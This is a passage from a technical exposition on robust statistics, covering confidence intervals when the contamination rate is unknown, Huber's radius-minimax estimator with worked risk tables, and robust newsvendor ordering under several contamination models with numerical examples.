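compared with 1/√n + ε\* if the analyst knows the rate. On clean data the second term of each expression is zero. With a million clean cases and constants left out, the length is 0.27 when the rate is unknown and 0.001 when it is known. Halving the 0.001 takes four times as many cases. Halving the 0.27 takes 10²⁴ cases, because log n has to quadruple.

Clean data are no protection, because a contaminated normal distribution can imitate a clean one with a different mean. Suppose the data really come from N(0, 1). Someone claims that the mean is r and that 5% of the cases are contamination. For the claim to fit exactly, the contaminant must have the density

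q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r),

where φ is the standard normal density. A density cannot be negative, so exp(rx − r²/2) must not exceed 20/19. This holds for all x up to roughly 0.051/r and fails beyond that. With r = 0.01, the failure begins at about 5.1, a value that clean data exceed only once in seven million cases. Luo and Gao alter the distribution in this far tail to obtain a valid contaminant. A sample of a million will usually contain no case from the region where the two explanations differ, so an interval that is valid under both must usually contain both 0 and 0.01.

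A larger sample includes values further into the tail, so we can rule out smaller shifts. But the largest of n normal values grows only like √(2 log n), so the smallest shift we can rule out shrinks like 1/√(log n).

### An interval built from quantiles

Luo and Gao also construct an interval that achieves this order. It uses the fact that any quantile of clean normal data can be used to find the mean. For example, the value exceeded by 4.55% of clean cases is 1.69 standard deviations above the mean, so subtracting that distance gives the mean. Adding high values can raise an upper quantile without limit, but contamination cannot lower it very far, because at least 95% of the cases are clean and have an upper tail of their own. An upper quantile therefore gives a reliable upper limit for the mean, and a lower quantile gives a reliable lower limit.

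Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal value exceeds t. The upper limit of the interval is the smallest value, over all t from 1.6 to a maximum that depends on n, of

(the value that a share 2Q(t) of the cases exceed) − t + 2/t.

The last term is a safety margin, and the lower limit is defined symmetrically. On clean data, the upper limit is 0.69 above the mean for t = 2 and 0.45 above it for t = 3. If 1% of the cases are enormous outliers, the formula for t = 3 uses the value that 0.27% of cases exceed, which is an outlier, so the limit is useless. The formula for t = 2 uses the value that 4.55% of cases exceed, and its limit is about 0.80 above the mean. Taking the smallest upper limit discards those based on outliers, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many outliers there are.

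The quantile formula performs less well in practice than the theory suggests because its constants are large. On a million clean cases, it gives a 95% interval about 0.9 long. The median plus or minus 0.07, an interval only 0.14 long, is also valid for every contamination rate up to 5%. At this sample size, the analyst does better to assume that the true rate is the 5% cap. The quantile formula would give a shorter interval only with far more cases than anyone could collect.

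A finer version of Luo and Gao's theorem keeps track of the cap. Writing c for the cap, the best length on clean data is of order

1/√n + c/√(log(nc² + e)),

where e is about 2.718. With a million cases and a cap of 5%, this comes to 0.019, again leaving out constants. A hundred times as many cases would reduce it to 0.014, whereas lowering the cap to 1% would reduce it to 0.006. With a cap of 1/√n, not knowing the rate costs no more than a constant factor. But the cap has to come from outside the data, since the sample gives no upper limit on the rate.

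The result also depends on the shape of the clean distribution. Laplace data have a density proportional to exp(−|x − θ|), which falls off more slowly than the normal density. For Laplace data, the same imitation is exact for any shift up to 0.051, even in the tails. The interval therefore can't be shorter than 0.051 even with an infinite clean sample, although the known-rate benchmark is the same as for normal data.

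The interval does not shrink for normal data either if the variance is unknown. A clean N(0, 1) is identical to a mixture in which 95% of the cases come from a normal distribution with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99, and the rest come from a suitable contaminant. Luo and Gao prove that knowing the standard deviation to within a factor of two is not enough to make the interval shrink. But if the analyst knows the contamination rate to within a factor of two, not knowing the variance widens the interval by at most a constant factor.

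### Many measurements and a computational barrier

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to d measurements. The interval becomes a region, and for a fixed confidence level its smallest possible diameter is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε\*)).

To build such a region, they project the data onto every possible direction, compute a one-dimensional limit in each, and keep the points that satisfy all the limits. The computing time grows exponentially with d.

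They also give evidence that no substantially faster method exists. Their proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data and cannot inspect individual cases. Many standard methods fit this description. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that obtaining them takes about d raised to a multiple of m cases. The proof constructs contaminated data whose first m moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of a clean normal distribution in every direction, so averages of simple functions do not reveal the contamination.

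Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm nearly matches this limit. It starts from a robust estimate of the mean and searches for the smallest share of the data it must discard for the moments of the rest to match those of a normal distribution centred on that estimate. A smaller share gives a smaller region. Matching the whole distribution would be too strict, because even a slight error in the centre would raise the required share to 100%.

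The algorithm uses dᵐ cases and adds a term of order 1/√m to the best possible diameter. With d = 100 measurements and m = 4, that is 100 million cases. Halving the added term requires m = 16, which means 10³² cases. Estimating the mean avoids this problem, since fast algorithms come close to the benchmark without knowing the contamination rate.

### Proportions, measurement noise and regression

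Not knowing the rate can be an even bigger problem for yes-or-no data. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) consider a sample with 10% ones and 90% zeros. The true proportion may be 10%, or it may be zero with 10% contamination. Any interval that allows for both must be at least 0.1 long, regardless of the sample size. But if every observation is zero, the interval can be very short, because contamination cannot hide ones that would otherwise be there. With 1,000 zeros and a rate known to be below one half, a 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.015. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for random networks with some contaminated nodes, the interval for the connection probability cannot get shorter as the contamination rate falls.

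An analyst who knows how the contamination arises can get a shorter confidence interval. In Efron's two-groups model, the contaminated objects have different true values, but the instrument measures every object with the same normal noise. For example, a sequencing experiment may include a few cells of the wrong type but read every cell properly. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, show that the best interval length on clean data is then of order n^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million cases. If the noise variance is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.18. In either case, not knowing the contamination rate doesn't make the point estimate less accurate. The analyst has to commit to the model in advance, because no interval that is valid for arbitrary contamination can be as short.

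In one form of regression, the extra cost disappears entirely. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study the model y = βx + z, where a share ε\* of the noise terms z can be anything, but z is independent of x. They test each candidate slope b by computing the average of

g(bx − y) · x,

where g is a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single outlier can dominate. At the true slope, bx − y is simply −z. Since x is symmetric around zero and independent of z, the average is then close to zero whatever the contaminant is. Its random variation is of order 1/√n at most, at any contamination rate. The interval consists of the slopes that pass this test, and the cutoff does not depend on ε\*.

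The length of the interval is of order 1/(√n(1 − ε\*)), so going from clean data to 50% contamination only doubles it. This order is the best possible even when the rate is known. Xie and colleagues extend the method to several explanatory variables, provided the number of cases is large compared with the square of the number of variables. Instead of requiring a known rate, the method assumes that errors in y are unrelated to x. A hospital could defend this assumption for random billing errors, but not if the errors were concentrated among its oldest patients. If contamination affects x as well as y, the best possible estimation error is of order √(d/n) + ε\*, where d here is the number of explanatory variables. Collecting more data cannot remove the second term, even when the rate is known.

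## Choosing one setting to limit the loss over all contamination levels

Lepski's method computes an estimate for every candidate rate and then uses the data to pick one. A simpler approach is to fix one setting in advance that is never much worse than the best setting for the true rate. Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel (2001), in *The costs of not knowing the radius*, found such settings for several standard estimation problems. For the mean of normal data, the mean squared error is at most 18.1% above the best achievable. They call the result the radius-minimax estimator, where "radius" means the amount of contamination.

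### Clipping and its cost

The estimator is Huber's, with a cutoff c. Suppose clean data are normal with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 1. For each candidate value t of the mean, take the distance of every observation from t, and replace distances above c by c and those below −c by −c. The estimate is the t at which these clipped distances add up to zero. For the observations

−1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 9

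and a cutoff of 0.718, the estimate is 0.07, while the plain average is 1.6. Changing the 9 to 900 would leave the estimate at 0.07. The cutoff acts as the robustness budget, with smaller values giving more protection. A very large cutoff gives the plain average, and as c approaches zero the estimator becomes the median.

Rieder and colleagues set the contaminated share to r/√n, so that the effect of contamination stays comparable with sampling error as the sample grows, and treat r as the unknown. With 100 observations, r = 0.5 means 5% contamination. Contamination that shrinks at the rate 1/√n is also roughly at the limit of what can be detected. Ruckdeschel (2010) explains in *Consequences of Higher Order Asymptotics for the MSE of M-estimators on Neighborhoods* that a test that counts outliers cannot detect a share that shrinks faster than this, but will eventually detect one that shrinks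 more slowly.

About r√n of the cases then come from the contaminant. If each can move the estimate by at most b/n, together they can move it by at most rb/√n. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this shift. Multiplied by n, it becomes the formula that Kohl, Ruckdeschel and Rieder (2009), in *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General Smoothly Parametrized Models*, use:

risk = V + r²b²,

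where V is n times the variance on clean data and b is the maximum influence of one observation. For a clipped normal sample,

b = c / (2Φ(c) − 1) and V = E[min(u², c²)] / (2Φ(c) − 1)²,

where u is a standard normal value and Φ(c) is the probability that it falls below c. The term 2Φ(c) − 1 is the share of clean cases within the cutoff. Only these cases respond to a small change in the true mean, so the fewer there are, the more weight each observation has.

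### Relative risk

For each r there is a best cutoff, but the analyst doesn't know r. Suppose the analyst uses the cutoff that would be best at some other value, s. Its relative risk at r is

(risk at r of the cutoff tuned for s) / (lowest risk of any cutoff at r).

A relative risk of 1.10 means an error 10% above the best. Relative risk is Savage's regret with division instead of subtraction. The radius-minimax estimator uses the s that minimizes the largest relative risk over the allowed range.

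To find that largest value, one only needs to check the two ends of the range of r. The risk of any cutoff is a straight line in r², and the ratio of two such lines never changes direction, so it is largest at one end of the range. A cutoff's relative risk is the largest ratio of its risk to that of any other cutoff, so it is also largest at an end. Kohl and colleagues add that the best compromise makes the relative risks at the two ends equal.

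### The calculation for normal data

Suppose the analyst knows nothing about r, so the range runs from zero to infinity. At r = 0 the plain average is best, with a risk of 1, so the relative risk of a cutoff is V. As r grows without limit, the term r²b² dominates, and the median is best because it has the smallest possible maximum influence, with b² = π/2 ≈ 1.571. The relative risk of a cutoff therefore approaches its own b² divided by 1.571. Raising the cutoff lowers the relative risk at r = 0 and raises the limit for large r.

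They meet at c = 0.718. About 52.7% of clean cases lie within this cutoff, and E[min(u², c²)] is 0.3283. So

V = 0.3283 / 0.5272² = 1.181,

b² = 0.718² / 0.5272² = 1.854,

and 1.854/1.571 = 1.181. The estimator is 18.1% worse than the best at both ends. In a set of lecture slides, Rieder (2013), in *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness*, gives the same value of 1.181 at r = 0, and Ruckdeschel gives 18.07% with the same cutoff.

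To find the r for which this cutoff is the best one, take the condition for the lowest risk:

r²c = E[max(|u| − c, 0)].

With c = 0.718, the right side is 0.277, so r² = 0.386 and r = 0.621, or 6.2% contamination at n = 100. The risk at this r is 1.181 + 0.386 × 1.854 = 1.897. Kohl and colleagues prove that the lowest risk in this problem always equals 1/(2Φ(c) − 1), which gives the same value, 1/0.5272 = 1.897.

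Between the two ends, the compromise costs much less:

| r | Share at n = 100 | Best cutoff | Lowest risk | Risk with cutoff 0.718 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no clipping | 1.000 | 1.181 | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.948 | 1.054 | 1.199 | 13.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.339 | 1.220 | 1.297 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.862 | 1.636 | 1.644 | 0.5% |
| 0.621 | 6.2% | 0.718 | 1.897 | 1.897 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.436 | 2.964 | 3.035 | 2.4% |
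| 2 | 20% | 0.162 | 7.787 | 8.599 | 10.4% |

The 6.2% is not an estimate of the contamination rate, only the rate at which the compromise happens to be exactly right.

Other common choices do worse by this standard. The usual cutoff of 1.345 has an excess of only 5% on clean data, but this approaches 71% as r grows. It is the best cutoff for r = 0.25, so adopting it by convention amounts to assuming that 2.5% of 100 observations are bad. The median's excess falls to zero as r grows, but on clean data the median is 57% worse than the plain average.

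The 18% also depends on what the analyst is estimating. For the standard deviation of normal data, Rieder and colleagues find that the smallest possible maximum excess is 50.5%, compared with 172.1% for the most robust estimator. In their other typical contamination models, the smallest possible maximum excess is less than one third. For the mean of data with many measurements per case, Rieder shows that the differences between settings vanish as the number of measurements grows, provided r stays below a fixed limit.

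### When the rate is roughly known

An analyst may be able to narrow the range, for instance from experience with similar records. Suppose the true r lies within a factor of three of some guess, a ninefold range. One setting can then keep the excess below 12.5% in most of the models that Rieder and colleagues studied. Rieder's later summary gives 12.5% as the maximum across all the models it covers.

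The excess is smaller for normal data. Ruckdeschel reports a maximum of 8.8% if the guess is within a factor of three of the true contamination level and 4.4% if it is within a factor of two, even for the least favorable guess. For a factor of three, the least favorable range runs from about r = 0.18 to 1.64, which is 1.8% to 16.4% contamination at n = 100. A cutoff of about 0.74 gives an excess of 8.8% at both ends.

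Kohl (2005), in *Numerical Contributions to the Asymptotic Theory of Robustness*, concludes that estimating the rate from the data "seems neither necessary nor worthwhile", provided the analyst uses the radius-minimax estimator. This is persuasive for the mean of normal data, where even a perfect estimate of the rate could reduce the error by no more than about 15% (1 − 1/1.181). It is less persuasive for the standard deviation, where the error could fall by up to about a third.

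### Ratios, differences and the allowed range

The error can be very large even when the relative excess is small. At r = 2 and n = 100, the compromise has a typical error of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on clean data. The best cutoff would have reduced this only to 0.28. A guarantee of being within 18% of the best therefore doesn't help an analyst who needs an error below 0.2.

Using a ratio also affects which cutoff is chosen. Savage's original rule subtracts the lowest risk instead of dividing by it. For large r, the risk of the 0.718 cutoff exceeds the median's by about 0.28r², and the risk of every other cutoff above zero exceeds it by some other multiple of r², so these gaps grow without limit. The median's risk is never more than 0.571 above the lowest risk, so minimax regret with subtraction gives the median when r has no upper limit. If r can be at most 2, subtraction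 gives a cutoff of about 0.48 and division gives 0.82.

Which version is better depends on the application. Division treats an increase in risk from 1 to 1.18 as equal to one from 100 to 118. That makes sense for a statistician comparing how much efficiency different methods waste. If the errors cost money, subtraction is better because the second increase costs a hundred times as much.

The allowed range matters just as much. Kohl gives the cutoffs for three ranges, and the excess of each follows from the risk formula:

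| Allowed range of r | Share at n = 100 | Cutoff | Maximum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1% to 4% | 1.356 | 2.3% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% to 20% | 0.824 | 14.9% |
| 0 to infinity | no limit | 0.718 | 18.1% |

The analyst has to choose these limits, as with the cap in Luo and Gao's confidence intervals. An unlimited range avoids the choice with fairly little added loss, but it gives implausible amounts of contamination as much weight as plausible ones. Kohl and colleagues note that the cutoff for an unlimited range is the same for many ways of measuring error, so the analyst also doesn't have to choose between, for example, squared and absolute error.

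### Fixed rates and small samples

In the model, the contaminated share falls as the sample grows, but there is no reason to expect this of real contamination. If clerks mistype 5% of entries, they will mistype 5% of a larger file too. In the formula, 5% is r = 0.5 at n = 100 but r = 5 at n = 10,000. The best cutoff therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.03, and the excess from using 0.718 rises from 0.5% to 16%, which is close to the 18% limit that still holds within the formula.

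The formula also becomes less accurate as the contaminated share increases. When 5% of the data lie far out on one side, it gives a shift of 0.063 in the median, close to the exact 0.066. At 20% it gives 0.25, but the exact shift is 0.32.

The result has some support at fixed rates. In one version of Huber's 1964 model, the share s is fixed but the contaminant must be symmetric around the true mean, so it adds variance but no bias. Rieder shows that the relative risks are the same as before when s equals r²/(1 + r²). The risk of the 0.718 cutoff is therefore within 18.1% of the best possible at every fixed share below 100%, though the cutoff is now optimal at 28% contamination instead of 6%. Symmetry is a strong assumption. An epidemic, for example, would raise a hospital's costs but would not lower them equally often.

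For small samples, Ruckdeschel works out the next term in the approximation. With symmetric clean data and symmetric clipping, the corrected risk is

V + r²b² + (r/√n) · [V + b²(1 + 2r²)].

The added term is always positive when there is contamination, partly because the number of bad cases varies from sample to sample. Ruckdeschel also calculates the exact risk numerically, leaving out samples in which at least half the cases are bad. For r = 0.5, with the best cutoff under each calculation, the results are:

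| Sample size | First formula | Corrected formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.636 | 2.271 | 3.039 |
| 100 | 1.636 | 1.840 | 1.879 |

With ten observations, the first formula gives little more than half the true risk, but correcting it hardly changes the compromise. At n = 100, the corrected cutoff is 0.722, the maximum excess is 17.96%, and the contamination rate for which the cutoff is exactly right falls from 6.2% to 5.6%. At n = 10, the cutoff is 0.749 and the maximum excess is 17.1%. The error in the formula affects all the cutoffs similarly, so much of it cancels in the ratio. However, the corrected formula used for the n = 10 figures still gives a risk well below the exact value.

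Kohl's exact calculations for 16 observations are therefore a useful check. On clean data, the 0.718 cutoff had a risk of 1.176, close to the predicted 1.181. At 5% contamination, its risk was 1.465, 3% above the 1.418 of the best cutoff for that sample size, while the median's risk was 1.713. In a sample this small, an analyst who knew the rate was exactly 5% and used the first formula's cutoff would have had a risk of 1.450, slightly worse than the 1.431 of the compromise cutoff for rates between 2.5% and 10%.

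Kohl also simulated contamination that is hard to notice. In 100,000 samples of 16, each observation had a 5% chance of being replaced by a value about 2.45 standard deviations above the mean. Four standard tests of normality each missed the contamination more than 93% of the time. The risk was 1.480 for the plain average, 1.462 for the 0.718 cutoff and 1.712 for the median. The 0.718 cutoff did only slightly better than the average because the replacement values were barely large enough to do harm. More extreme values would make the average much worse, but they could hardly raise the risk of the 0.718 cutoff, since its maximum at this contamination rate is 1.465.

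All these figures concern training contamination. An analyst could use the same rule for deployment contamination, but would have to calculate the risk of every setting at every rate. Assuming normal data with a known standard deviation makes that calculation possible here. A retailer deciding how much stock to order has no such formula for the risk, and would have to build a table of regrets from simulated demand.

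## Ordering stock before unseen demand spikes

In the newsvendor problem, a retailer has to order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Unsold stock and unmet demand both cost money, so the retailer looks for the order with the lowest expected cost. Past sales are a good guide to ordinary demand, but not to spikes of a kind that has never happened before. The retailer has to choose a robustness budget for these spikes, which then determines how many units to order.

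### From the budget to the order

Suppose each unsold unit costs 3 and each missing unit costs 8. In the retailer's records, demand is 20 on 80% of days and 50 on the other 20%. An order of 20 costs nothing on most days and 240 on the rest, an average of 48. An order of 50 leaves 30 units unsold on most days, which costs 90, and costs nothing on the rest, an average of 72. Without spikes above the recorded demand, 20 is the best order.

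Now let a share ε of days come from an arbitrary distribution of demand between 0 and 100. The expected cost is (1 − ε) times the average on ordinary days plus ε times the average on the other days. The opponent makes that second average as high as possible by putting every unusual day at the costliest level of demand, so the worst-case cost is

(1 − ε) · mean + ε · supremum,

where the supremum is the highest possible cost, or strictly the lowest ceiling that the costs never exceed. Chen and colleagues prove the formula for general losses and reference distributions. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, study a similar mixture of an average and a worst case, but their weight expresses how pessimistic the user wants to be and does not stand for a contamination rate.

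For an order of x units, the supremum is the larger of 3x, when nobody buys anything, and 8(100 − x), when demand is 100. Consider raising the order by one unit, starting somewhere between 20 and 50. On ordinary days this costs 3 in 80% of cases and saves 8 in 20%, a net cost of 0.8. On the worst unusual day it saves 8. The worst-case cost changes by

0.8(1 − ε) − 8ε = 0.8 − 8.8ε,

which is negative once ε exceeds 1/11. Above 50, an extra unit costs 3 on every ordinary day, so the change is 3 − 11ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 3/11. The order then rises to about 72.7 units, where 3x equals 8(100 − x). Ordering more would only increase the loss on a day with no demand.

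| Budget ε | Robust order |
|---|---|
| Below 1/11 (9.1%) | 20 |
| 1/11 to 3/11 (9.1% to 27.3%) | 50 |
| Above 3/11 | 72.7 |

Budgets of 10% and 25% give the same order, but lowering the budget from 10% to 9% changes the order by 30 units. The order jumps because the records contain only two levels of demand. If demand varies continuously, the same calculation gives an order that covers ordinary demand on a share 8/(11(1 − ε)) of days, as long as a spike still costs more than a day with no demand. That share is 73% at ε = 0, 81% at ε = 0.1 and 91% at ε = 0.2.

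### The cost of a wrong budget

Suppose that all the spikes turn out to be at 100. The expected cost of each order then depends on the true spike rate:

| True spike rate | Order 20 | Order 50 | Order 72.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 72 | 140.2 |
| 0.1 | 107.2 | 104.8 | 148.0 |
| 0.2 | 166.4 | 137.6 | 155.8 |
| Largest regret | 28.8 | 24 | 92.2 |

If the spikes never come, a 10% budget, which means ordering 50, costs the retailer 24 a day more than necessary, and a 30% budget costs 92 more. If a fifth of days are spikes, having no budget costs 28.8 more than ordering 50. Of these three orders, 50 has the smallest maximum regret.

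The choice is close and depends on which rates the retailer lists. If the highest listed rate were 15%, the largest regret for an order of 20 would be only 15.6, and minimax regret would pick 20. It stops picking 20 once the highest listed rate passes 2/11, or about 18%. Dividing by the best cost instead of subtracting it, as in the radius-minimax estimator, would also pick 20. The cost of ordering 20 is never more than 21% above the best of the three, while the cost of ordering 50 is 50% above the best when there are no spikes.

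An order of about 36 has a largest regret of 13.1, which is lower than for any of the three. The retailer would never find it by trying out budgets, because the robust order jumps from 20 to 50 at ε = 1/11, the only budget at which all the orders in between tie. To limit regret, it therefore makes more sense to search over orders directly than over budgets.

Setting the budget to the true spike rate can still give a poor order. Suppose 10% of days are spikes, but demand on those days is only 40. A budget of 10% still gives an order of 50, with an expected cost of 67.8, whereas an order of 20 has an expected cost of 59.2. The formula assumes the spikes will be as harmful as possible, but here they are fairly mild.

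### Adding days, deleting days, or both

In Huber's model, an opponent adds high-cost days to the ordinary ones, while in CVaR the opponent deletes the lowest-cost ordinary days, which Chen and colleagues call trimming. If the opponent can delete a share ε of ordinary days, the worst-case cost is the average over the costliest 1 − ε share.

Total variation allows both. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An opponent who can go up to a distance ε from ordinary demand takes the cheapest share ε of days and moves it to the costliest level of demand. This gives a worst-case cost of

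(1 − ε) · CVaR + ε · supremum,

where CVaR is again the average of the worst 1 − ε share. To prove this, Chen and colleagues split any distribution within distance ε into a part that it shares with ordinary demand and a part that it doesn't. The shared part is a trimmed version of ordinary demand, so its average cost is at most the CVaR term. The rest can cost no more than the supremum.

With ε = 0.1, the costs in the example are:

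| | Order 20 | Order 41.8 | Order 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 48 | 65.5 | 72 |
| Trimming | 53.3 | 65.5 | 80 |
| Huber contamination | 107.2 | 105.5 | 104.8 |
| Total variation | 112 | 105.5 | 112 |

With a budget of 10%, the retailer orders 20 units under trimming, 50 under Huber contamination and 41.8 under total variation. At 41.8 units, a day with demand of 20 costs as much as a day with demand of 50, so deleting days makes no difference. Trimming therefore never leads to an order above 41.8 units, even with a budget of 90%. A 10% budget can't be carried over from one method to another, because the amount of protection it gives depends on the method.

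### Demand without a ceiling

The limit of 100 was an assumption. Without one, the supremum is infinite for every order, so with any budget above zero the formula gives sensible and absurd orders the same value.

An arbitrary ceiling can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the budget. In the example, raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the order for budgets below 3/11. Above that, the order is 8/11 of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, increasing the budget from 27% to 28% raises the order from 50 to 727.

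Simulating many days of demand and using the worst of them doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues show that even the best order has a worst simulated cost of at least

hb/(h + b) · (highest demand − lowest demand),

where h is the cost of an unsold unit and b the cost of a missing one. With costs of 3 and 8, this is 2.18 times the range, or 218 for demand between 0 and 100. If ordinary demand has no upper limit, a longer simulation produces more extreme days, and the worst-case cost keeps growing. It then depends on how long the retailer runs the computer.

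Chen and colleagues instead calculate the supremum over a bounded region that they can certify to hold most of ordinary demand. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use part of the training data to define a score for each day. By default this is the distance from average demand, adjusted for how much each item's demand varies and how the items move together.
2. Calculate the scores of the m remaining days and sort them.
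3. Set the cutoff at the score with rank m(1 − γ + r), rounded up, where γ is the share of ordinary demand that may lie outside and r = √(ln(2/δ)/2m) allows for sampling error.

The region consists of all demands with scores up to the cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains at least a share 1 − γ of ordinary demand. For m = 1,000 and γ = δ = 0.05, r is 0.043 and the cutoff is the 993rd lowest score. The guarantee depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it holds even if demand has infinite variance. However, with δ = 0.05, the retailer needs 738 days of data for the last two steps to certify γ = 0.05, and about 18,400 days to certify γ = 0.01.

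A simpler method is to allow each item's demand to vary by up to three standard deviations from its average. Chen and colleagues give an example in which no day's demand stays within these limits. Suppose a shop sells ten items, and every day exactly one of them, chosen at random, sells one unit more or less than usual. Each item then has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the limits are 0.95 units on either side of its average, and the daily change of one unit always exceeds them.

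The shape of the region also matters. Suppose two items are substitutes, so one sells more exactly when the other sells less. A box with separate limits for each item lets the opponent raise both demands at once, which never happens in the data. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer an ellipsoid, which accounts for how demands move together.

The certificate applies only to ordinary demand, since the retailer has no spikes to calibrate with. In Chen and colleagues' guarantee for contaminated demand, the expected cost can exceed the formula by an extra amount to cover whatever lies outside the region. In one version this amount is

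M · √((1 − ε\*)γ + ε\*u),

where u is the share of spikes that fall outside the region and M is the square root of the average squared cost after deployment. With ε\* = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, it is 0.2M if all the spikes fall inside and 0.49M if they all fall outside. The retailer knows none of ε\*, u and M in advance, so this version of the guarantee explains where the risk comes from but doesn't give a number to plan with.

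### An experiment with five items

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated demand for five items, also with costs of 3 and 8. Ordinary demand followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution but produces extreme values much more often. Each item had an average demand of 30 and a scale, or typical spread, between 10 and 14. As specified, this distribution gives negative demand about 3% of the time for the least variable item and 6% for the most variable.

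The training data were 2,000 days without spikes. The test data were 500 days on which 0%, 10% or 20% of demands were spikes, and the experimenters repeated the whole experiment 100 times. In a spike, demand for all five items rose together by an average of six times their scale, to between 90 and 114 units.

Chen and colleagues tried 24 budgets for their own method, from just above 0 up to 1. They compared it with outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO and three methods based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The first KL method builds its ambiguity set around the training sample, and the second builds it around the predictions of a Bayesian model. The third, KL-BDRO, averages the worst-case cost over many plausible versions of that model. The researchers tried 24 radii for each,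 up to 25.

They judged the orders by the mean and standard deviation of their cost on the test data, and by a combined score, the average of the two. With 10% or 20% spikes, their method had the lowest combined score and the best trade-off between mean and variance. Without spikes, it was too cautious at large budgets, where outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO and KL-BDRO did better, but at its best budget it was about as good as the best of the other methods.

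The combined measure favours caution even when demand never spikes. In the one-item example without spikes, an order of 20 has a mean cost of 48 and a standard deviation of 96, which average to 72. An order of 50 has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 36, which average to 54. By this measure 50 is the better order, although it costs 24 more a day on average. A retailer who cares only about average cost would order 20 instead.

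With γ = 0.05, the certified region should also contain nearly all the spikes, provided the fitted spread is close to the true one. In units of the demand distribution's scale, and allowing for correlation, the region should then extend to about 13 from the centre, while a typical spike is at about 8.5. But containing the spikes may not have mattered much. With 20% spikes, results were similar for all values of γ from 0.05 to just under 0.10, even though the region extends only to about 7 at γ = 0.09. In the one-item example, too, the height of the ceiling often has no effect on the order. At γ = 0.10 and above, larger budgets stopped adding much protection. At γ = 0.043, the smallest value that the data could certify, the cutoff was the single highest score, and the results for large budgets became unstable.

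Raising the budget for KL-BDRO eventually had no effect. The method uses 50 simulated demands at a time, and the opponent can change their weights within a KL ball but can't add new demands. Once the ball's radius reaches ln 50, about 3.9, the opponent can put all the weight on the demand with the highest cost, so radii of 5 and 10 gave the same results.

A sweep like this shows the consequences of each budget under each spike rate. Small budgets looked good on clean data and larger ones looked good under spikes, so a retailer who doesn't know which to expect can't choose a budget from the sweep alone. Picking the lowest point on the curve for 20% spikes would be oracle selection, because it relies on test data that contain 20% spikes. The retailer could apply minimax regret to the simulated costs, as in the one-item example, but would first have to decide which rates and what kind of spikes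 to include.

### The two parameters of outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

The Wasserstein method in this comparison has two parameters, a radius and an outlier fraction. The radius limits how far, on average, the true data can be from the recorded data. The outlier fraction is the share of records that may be completely wrong and can be ignored when the method measures this distance.

Suppose a shop's ten demand records should be eight 20s and two 50s, but a clerk typed one of the 50s as 5,000. The Wasserstein distance between the records and the correct data is 495, since a tenth of the data has to move by 4,950. With an outlier fraction of 0.1, the method can discard the 5,000 and give the other nine records equal weight. The distance then falls to 2.7, so an ambiguity set of radius 5 is large enough to include the correct data.

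In the worst-case calculation, however, the opponent decides which records to discard, and would rather keep the 5,000 and drop a low-cost day. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* therefore adds a limit on how widely the clean data can spread around a robust estimate of their centre. If this limit is tight enough, the opponent has to discard the 5,000, because no distribution near a set of records that includes it can satisfy the limit.

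Knowing the radius and either the outlier fraction or the spread, each to within a constant factor, is enough to match the paper's error bounds. A user who knows the fraction, for example, can keep doubling the limit on the spread until at least one distribution satisfies all the conditions. A user who knows neither the fraction nor the spread cannot tell outliers from good data, as with Jain and colleagues' zeros and tens. Upper limits on the radius, fraction and spread also give a valid guarantee, but the resulting decision may be too cautious.

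The radius has to come from outside the training data. The proof uses a loss of z/θ + θ, where z is the true value and the user chooses θ. Suppose all the training data are at zero and a rule picks θ = 1. If the true value is 100, the loss is 101, while someone who knew how far the data could shift would have picked θ = 10 and lost 20. This gap grows without bound as the shift grows. As with the deployment contamination rate, the training data are the same whatever the size of the shift, so no rule can adapt to it.

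Chen and colleagues set the radius to 5 and tried 21 outlier fractions below 0.5. They then fixed the fraction at 0.2, to match the test data with 20% spikes, and varied the radius from 0 to 50. The results changed only modestly.

The method was designed to handle bad records in the training data, but the training data here had none, so neither sweep tests it on its intended problem. An outlier fraction of 0.2 lets the opponent ignore a fifth of the good records, which isn't the same as preparing for spikes on a fifth of future days. A radius of 5 is also small for these spikes. An average spike is about 162 units from average demand across the five items, so a 10% spike rate shifts the distribution by at least 16 and a 20% rate by at least 32. Without discarding any records, a radius of 5 could cover a spike rate of at most 3%.

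A larger radius might not have helped much, because of the shape of the newsvendor cost. In the one-item problem with no upper limit on demand, an opponent can move a small share of days so far up that every order falls short. Each unit of radius then adds 8 to the worst-case cost of every order, so the best order stays the same. Discarding records and limiting the spread complicate the calculation in the full method, but the same effect probably helps explain why the radius made so little difference.

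## Choosing a portfolio within a Wasserstein ball

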